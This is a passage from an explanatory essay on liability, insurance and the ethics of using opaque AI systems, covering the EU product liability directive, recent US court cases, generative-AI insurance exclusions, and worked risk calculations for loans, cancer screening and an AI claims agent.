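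Even the directive that survived may not be available everywhere on time. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). An Austrian patient can't just sue a company under the directive itself, because directives do not normally bind private parties directly. Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could.

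### US cases from 2025 and 2026

US law has no equivalent of the EU's presumption for complex technology, but claimants have broad rights to obtain documents before trial. State law governs most injury claims, and many states require people who allege a defective design to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Showing this for a neural network seems very difficult, but claimants can often criticise the design around the network instead.

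Benavides v. Tesla concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing one person beside it and seriously injuring another. The claimants argued that Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. They could argue this without explaining Autopilot's internal calculations. An expert working for them recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

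In August 2025 a federal jury set compensation at $129 million and held Tesla 33% responsible, so its share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Under the new EU rules, a maker in Tesla's position could owe the victims all the compensation, because another person's fault does not reduce its liability to them.

Garcia v. Character Technologies tested whether product liability law applies to a chatbot app. A mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

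The health insurance case Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth avoided some of these questions by relying on a contract. Patients alleged that the insurer had used an algorithm to cut off their care, although its documents promised that clinical staff or doctors would make the decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let the contract claims continue. A court can decide those claims without examining the algorithm, as with the household claim for a leak.

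### Why not understanding a system is no defence

A company cannot avoid liability just by showing that it does not understand its own system. In negligence cases, courts compare its conduct with that of a reasonably careful company. A careful hospital that cannot explain how a tumour detector reaches its results would at least test it on images from its own scanners. Strict liability depends mainly on whether the product was defective, so the maker's understanding of it matters little.

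The EU directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the maker controlled the product. But people can discover a defect without being able to explain it. Even if the maker of the scan software does not know why it misses tumours on one type of scanner, a test on 200 known tumours would reveal the defect, because the software would miss about 60 instead of the expected 12. According to Reed Smith, Germany is keeping the defence, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

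A hospital that only uses the software can defend itself more easily. If it tested the software properly and found nothing wrong, it probably took reasonable care, even if nobody there knew how the software worked. The patient must then claim against the maker, and bears the loss if that claim fails.

### How an insurer prices the risk

A company that expects to be liable will usually want insurance. A simple formula for the price is

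premium = claim frequency × average claim + expenses + cost of capital

The last term covers the cost of holding money in reserve for bad years. The insurer in the earlier example covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim this year. If the average claim is £2 million, expected claims are £20,000 per hospital.

The insurer does not know how often a new system will lead to claims. If hospitals have used the system for a combined 300 years without a claim, the 3/p rule shows only that the annual claim rate is probably below 1%. The right charge for expected claims could therefore be anywhere between almost nothing and £20,000.

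Severity depends partly on how quickly somebody notices a fault. A fault that injures five patients a month, at £100,000 each, costs £500,000 if the hospital finds it after one month and £12 million if it takes two years. An opaque system can increase this cost because it may take longer to recognise a pattern of errors and trace it to the system.

Correlation, which rises when hospitals buy from a few suppliers, affects the amount the insurer must hold in reserve. If n hospitals each have a probability p of a claim, and the correlation between any two is ρ, the standard deviation of the number of claims is

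√[n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)]

For the 1,000 hospitals, this is about three claims if they are independent and 22 if the correlation is only 0.05. Suppose the insurer holds two standard deviations in reserve and this money costs it 10% a year. The cost of capital then rises from about £1,300 to £9,000 per hospital, although the expected number of claims is the same. (Two standard deviations may also be too little for correlated risks, because a very bad year is more likely.)

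The Geneva Association (2025), an insurance industry body, found that insurers have few past claims from which to estimate how often generative AI will cause losses or how large the average loss will be. A single failure could also affect many customers and several types of policy at once. The association considers traditional AI, such as a model built for one prediction task, relatively insurable because its risks are easier to predict and measure. Such a model can still be opaque, so insurability doesn't depend on explainability alone.

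### The AI exclusions of 2026

Many US insurers have responded by preparing to exclude generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording through its ISO forms, made three exclusions available from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes what each removes from commercial liability cover when generative AI causes the loss:

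| Form | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Verisk's generative AI exclusions apply whether or not anyone can explain the system. They cover models trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", a US association of insurance agents. A claims agent built on a language model clearly fits this definition. A tumour detector that outputs only a risk score probably doesn't, although an insurer might argue that a score is a "response".

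Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports that insurers were filing such exclusions with state regulators in early 2026, about 40% of them for policies that pay only once another policy has reached its limit. Filing a form allows an insurer to use it but doesn't require it to, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. Insurance News reports that, according to the broker Gallagher, the exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies.

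Some companies may not realise they are uninsured. In the Geneva Association's survey of six countries, published before the new forms took effect, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI. If a policy excludes the harm, the company is still liable to the people it injures but has to pay them from its own funds. If it can't, they may get nothing.

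### Specialist cover and the evidence it requires

A few insurers sell cover for AI-related losses. The Geneva Association describes a Munich Re policy that pays for a customer's own financial losses when an AI system fails, without anyone having to sue. Experts examine the system first, and the price depends on its error rate. Armilla, backed by two syndicates at the Lloyd's insurance market, covers legal costs and damages when a model performs worse than expected, including when a language model generates false information. AXA XL has extended its cyber insurance to include tampering with training data and some breaches of the AI Act, mainly for companies that develop and run their own generative models.

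The Geneva Association suggests that insurers could also require audits, outside certification, incident reports and limits on how customers use a system. Audits might include explanations, but error rates and incident reports do not require explanations. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re argues in the same report that insurers can judge generative AI applications by how well they predict, even without understanding how they work.

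That approach works best when future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a detector gets 4% of 10,000 test cases wrong, and a policy pays if the error rate on the next 10,000 exceeds 6%. If the cases stay similar, chance alone will almost never push the rate that high, so the insurer is mostly pricing the risk that the cases will change. It could price that risk better if it knew which patterns the detector relied on.

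### Does liability favour explainable systems?

Liability gives companies some reason to choose systems they can explain. A maker that can see how its model reaches a result may find a fault before it injures anyone. The EU's presumption of defect in complex cases also puts opaque products at a disadvantage, since a patient would rarely need the presumption to prove a defect in a short scorecard.

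So far, though, there is better evidence that liability encourages testing and record-keeping. The claimants in the Tesla case relied on crash data and choices engineers had made around the network. Munich Re prices its policy using error rates. In the scan example, test results established the defect, and a saved copy of the software would let the maker challenge causation. Nobody has yet measured how the EU's new rules change companies' choices, because the rules do not apply until next week.

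Liability also gives makers a financial reason to choose the more accurate model. If a readable scan model missed 50 more tumours a year than a neural network, and each miss cost its maker £200,000, the maker would need to save more than £10 million a year elsewhere to justify using it. For loans, a readable model is often almost as accurate, so explainability would cost much less. But the directive does not cover a refused applicant's financial loss. The EU's strict liability therefore applies mainly to physical injuries, including those caused by the image-reading systems that are hardest to replace with readable models.

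Relying on tests and records also has a weakness, because a company may prefer not to run a test that could later be used against it. The directive lets a court presume a defect when a maker withholds results, but this may not help if the results never existed. In a negligence claim, failing to test could itself be the fault. Insurers can act earlier by refusing to cover a tumour detector until its maker has tested it on every type of scanner its customers use.

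## When is an opaque system worth using?

Liability law and insurance leave most organisations free to buy an opaque system, so those organisations have to decide whether it is worth the risk. Philosophers disagree about whether good results can justify relying on a system that nobody can understand. Much of the argument is about how closely such a system resembles drugs and human experts, which people often trust without knowing how they work.

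### Treatments that nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for over half a century and still aren't sure why it works.

Plausible explanations have often misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Researchers stopped one trial of vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took the supplements developed more of it. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

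Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that a model should have to pass the same kind of trial as a drug, one that compares it with the best alternative for a specific use. In their view, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it leads to avoidable deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that preferring interpretable models is a "lethal prejudice".

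Part of the case for interpretable systems is practical, since clinicians may prefer them. Suppose an opaque tool would find ten more of every 100 tumours if doctors always followed it, but they follow it in only three cases out of ten. It then finds three more. An interpretable tool that would find six more if always followed, and that doctors follow in eight cases out of ten, finds almost five more.

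*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) reports interviews with 20 finance professionals, who mostly treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites. Whether staff then adopted a system depended largely on how easy it was to understand. One developer had to translate SHAP charts into familiar terms because business colleagues could not follow them. But this argument for readable models depends on staff preferences, which a convincing trial might change.

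Defenders of opaque systems also have an answer to the case of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. They would use each model only for the decisions it was tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Under that rule, hospitals could not use a prediction of deaths under normal care to decide who can go home. The rule is sensible, but the researchers noticed the mismatch in the pneumonia case only because they could read a similar model.

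### Drugs stay the same and models change

Evidence from a trial goes out of date much faster for an AI model than for a drug. An aspirin tablet made next year will contain the same molecule as one from an old trial, and human bodies change very slowly. A model can change overnight when its developer retrains it, and its inputs can change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

The difference between drugs and AI models is one of degree. Doctors often give drugs to patients who are older or sicker than the people in the trials, and have to judge whether the results still apply. An organisation can make a model more like a drug by keeping one version, using it only on the kinds of input the trial covered, and testing it again after every change. A tumour detector that runs unchanged on one type of scanner is fairly close to a drug in this respect, but a claims agent is not if its vendor replaces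 the language model every few months.

### Trust based on a record of reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a result if the process behind it is usually right, even if nobody can follow that process. They call this view computational reliabilism. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, a hospital would look for four kinds of evidence:

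- **Verification and validation:** the program's results match known solutions and experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** the results do not depend on an arbitrary simplification in the model.
- **Track record:** earlier uses of such programs have succeeded or failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists have judged the program and its results.

One objection to post-hoc explanations is that the tool that produces them may be as opaque as the model, which only moves the problem. This is a fair objection to SHAP or saliency maps, which somebody has to test before relying on them. It does not apply to a scorecard, which people can read without a second program.

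Reliability also depends on where people use a system. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. A hospital therefore can't rely on another's results without checking that its own patients and practices are similar.

A reliable result does not settle what to do. Suppose a program correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma accept that doctors need more than reliability to justify acting. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this gap between reliability and justified action, and still see reasons to fear such algorithms. A hospital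 can narrow the gap by deciding openly how high the risk must be before doctors treat a baby, and why. People can then debate that threshold even if nobody can explain the risk score.

### Do people meet the standard set for AI?

People's own accounts of their decisions are often unreliable. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise asks whether a loan officer who refuses a mortgage really knows how much her view of the economy influenced her. Appeal courts are usually reluctant to overrule a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest, although nobody can inspect how the judge formed it. According to Young (2022), the researcher Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms than to human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand the human ones.

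Some philosophers argue that critics apply a double standard if they demand more transparency from AI than from the people who now make the same decisions. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that AI and people are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar surroundings, so their hidden processes are fairly alike. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. Hill's concern is how "stable, uniform, and safe" the hidden processes are.

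A bank manager knows roughly why loan officers make bad decisions, for example because they are tired or favour applicants who resemble them. A model might instead penalise everyone whose documents arrived in a certain file format, an error no manager would think to check for.

Uniform human errors are not always safer, though. If most loan officers share a prejudice, an applicant will meet it at every bank. Familiar human mistakes can also be very dangerous, as driving shows. An assessor can run a model on the same file hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the file. An opaque model's mistakes may therefore be harder to predict than a person's but easier to test for.

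After an accident, the standard of explanation can also reasonably differ between people and machines. If a human driver hits a barrier because of glare, that explanation may be enough. If a driverless car does the same, engineers need a technical explanation so they can correct every other car that runs the same software.

### Reasons that people can contest

The comparisons with drugs and experts mostly concern whether decisions are right, but people may deserve reasons even for correct decisions. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a right to those reasons on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence an institution's rules, adapt to them and challenge mistakes. This ability matters most when people cannot realistically avoid the institution.

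In one of the paper's examples, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them, although he was qualified. The applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people without a lawyer in the family would not have filed one, because an applicant can't learn from a low score what was unfair about it.

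Another example is an Australian government algorithm that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The algorithm would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, which could lead to a demand that the person repay benefits they had correctly claimed while out of work. The method is simple, and anyone who knows it can spot this mistake, so claimants needed the government to disclose it. Replacing it with a more readable model would not have helped them.

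Vredenburgh would allow institutions to keep complex models if they explained decisions with simpler, high-level rules. This is much less demanding than giving up the models, but Rudin's objection to imitating them still applies. When the simpler rules explain a decision wrongly, the person affected may spend months fixing the wrong problem.

Other writers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases there is none. Cordasco and Véliz argue in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that self-advocacy alone cannot support one. In some decisions, such as choosing between very different candidates for a senior job, people discover which qualities matter only as they compare the candidates. Requiring explanations that are both true and independently checkable would make such decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz say that where people are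 owed such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. This dispute changes little for US lenders, because the law already requires them to give reasons for refusing credit.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) focuses on the role AI plays. It advises against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs, but accepts opaque systems in other roles, even for high-risk decisions. Its warning fits the evidence that people are poor at catching a system's mistakes. A bank that uses a language model only to extract facts for a scorecard would already be following the paper's advice.

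### A calculation over 10,000 cases

An organisation can compare the known benefit of an opaque system with the possible cost of a fault that nobody has found. Suppose that in 10,000 cases a readable model makes 500 errors and an opaque model makes 400. The opaque model also has an extra probability q, compared with the readable one, of containing a hidden flaw. If it has the flaw, it makes E more errors before somebody finds it. The opaque model is better on expected errors if

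400 + q × E < 500

so q × E must be less than 100. The largest acceptable q depends on how much damage the flaw does before somebody finds it:

| Extra errors before discovery (E) | q must be below |
|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 500 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 2% |

Monitoring can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. If the flaw causes 50 extra errors a week, E is 1,000 if the organisation finds it after 20 weeks and 200 if it finds it after four. With the lower E, the organisation can accept a q five times as high.

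Nobody can measure q directly, but a track record gives a rough estimate. If none of nine comparable systems turned out to have a serious flaw, the rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to software gives the next system a 1 in 11 chance of having one, or about 9%. With E at 1,000, that is only just low enough. The estimate assumes that somebody looked hard for flaws in the other nine. It is often easier to work backwards from the table and ask whether anyone has good reason to believe that q is below 10%.

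### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If each error caused by the flaw does five times as much harm as an ordinary one, q × E × 5 must be less than 100. With E at 1,000, q must then be below 2% instead of 10%.

It also leaves out who is harmed. Suppose q is 20% and E is 200, so the flaw adds 40 expected errors and the opaque model is still expected to make 60 fewer errors overall. If all the errors from the flaw would affect one group that makes up a tenth of the cases, that group avoids about ten ordinary errors but faces 40 expected errors from the flaw. The group therefore has about 30 more expected errors, while everyone else has about 90 fewer. A hospital might find this unacceptable even though the total falls.

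An average also doesn't show how bad the worst case could be. If q is 5% and E is 1,000, the opaque model's expected total is 450 errors, but it will make either about 400, with a probability of 95%, or about 1,400. An organisation that can afford to compensate 500 people may not survive compensating 1,400, especially if its insurer covers many others that use the same model.

Finally, the calculation counts only wrong decisions, so it leaves out any duty to give true reasons for correct ones.

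### Five questions to ask in order

These points suggest a sequence of questions for anyone considering an opaque system:

1. **Is a readable model as good?** If a serious attempt to build one gives about the same accuracy on recent cases, the organisation should normally use it and can stop here.
2. **How soon and how surely will people see errors?** The answer largely determines E. Some errors never come to light, such as refusing an applicant who would have repaid.
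3. **Can somebody reverse the harm?** An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim late, with interest, but a doctor may be unable to cure a cancer found a year late.
4. **Who is owed reasons, and of what kind?** If the organisation cannot give them truthfully, it should not let the system make the decision, however accurate it is.
5. **What is the alternative?** An opaque system with known weaknesses may still be better than tired staff, a long queue or no service at all.

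### A loan refusal

For loans, a readable model is often almost as accurate as an opaque one, so many lenders can stop at the first question. Suppose a bank finds that an opaque model would make 80 fewer errors in 10,000 decisions than a readable one. Defaults take months to appear and wrongful refusals stay hidden, so a flaw in the opaque model might add 2,000 errors before anyone noticed. The bank would need good evidence that q, the chance of such a flaw, was below 4%, which seems hard to get for such a small gain. It could find errors sooner by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to pay for their defaults.

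The bank must also give each refused applicant true reasons, so it would have to test an explanation tool as well as the model.

An opaque system is easier to justify when the alternative is to offer nothing. Evite and colleagues interviewed someone who had worked on an opaque model for a bank in Asia. The model used information such as app logins and cash-machine use to choose which existing clients to offer pre-approved credit. The bank's credit card base grew by 40%, and losses stayed within its limits. Clients who got no offer had not been refused anything they had asked for, so the bank had less to explain. If it used the same model to reject applications, it would need reasons that applicants could check.

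### A screening scan

For scans, the realistic alternative to an opaque model is usually more work for radiologists, who also miss cancers, rather than an interpretable model. The Swedish mammography trial is good evidence that one particular system can help radiologists, at least in the conditions the trial covered.

Doctors discover false alarms within weeks through further tests, but a missed cancer may take up to two years to come to light. The hospital can find some faults sooner by running the software on a fixed set of scans with known tumours after every update or change of scanner. This would reveal a general loss of accuracy within a day, but not a problem with a type of tumour missing from the set. Because a late diagnosis can do permanent harm, the hospital should give missed cancers much more weight than false alarms.

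Patients need to know what a finding means and what they can do about it. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors can explain the possible treatments, and patients can choose between them, even if the doctors cannot explain the algorithm. An opaque detector is therefore worth using if a relevant trial supports it, the hospital has tested it on its own scanners, and a radiologist still reads every scan. The case is weaker for software that dismisses scans without a radiologist, because a trial of radiologists and software working together does not show how well the software works alone.

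### An agent that settles claims

A readable model cannot interpret plumbers' reports and customers' letters by itself, so an insurer would compare an AI claims agent with its human adjusters. The answers to the other questions depend on whether the agent pays a claim or refuses it. A wrong payment mainly costs the insurer money, but a wrong refusal harms a claimant, who is owed an explanation based on the policy and the facts.

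The insurer could therefore let the agent pay straightforward claims and send an adjuster every claim it would otherwise refuse. The adjuster would see the relevant documents, without a recommendation, and make the decision, so the agent would never refuse a claim alone. Suppose 10,000 claims arrive in a year and the agent would pay 8,000 of them. If an adjuster needs 12 minutes per claim, deciding the other 2,000 takes 400 hours, which is 80% less than the 2,000 hours needed to decide them all.

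Customers complain about wrong refusals but rarely about wrong payments, so the insurer also has to check a random sample of payments. Suppose a new flaw makes the agent accept invoices from repair firms that do not exist, affecting 5% of its payments. If staff check 20 random payments a week and always recognise a fake invoice, they have a 95% chance of finding one within three weeks. The agent makes about 160 payments a week, so it would have paid about 24 fake invoices by then. If it otherwise made 100 fewer errors a year than the adjusters, it would still make fewer errors over the year, even if the flaw were certain to occur.

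The insurer should still limit the size of claims the agent can pay, because one very large fake invoice could cost more than all the others combined. It should also repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the language model, and have adjusters decide every claim until the new version passes.
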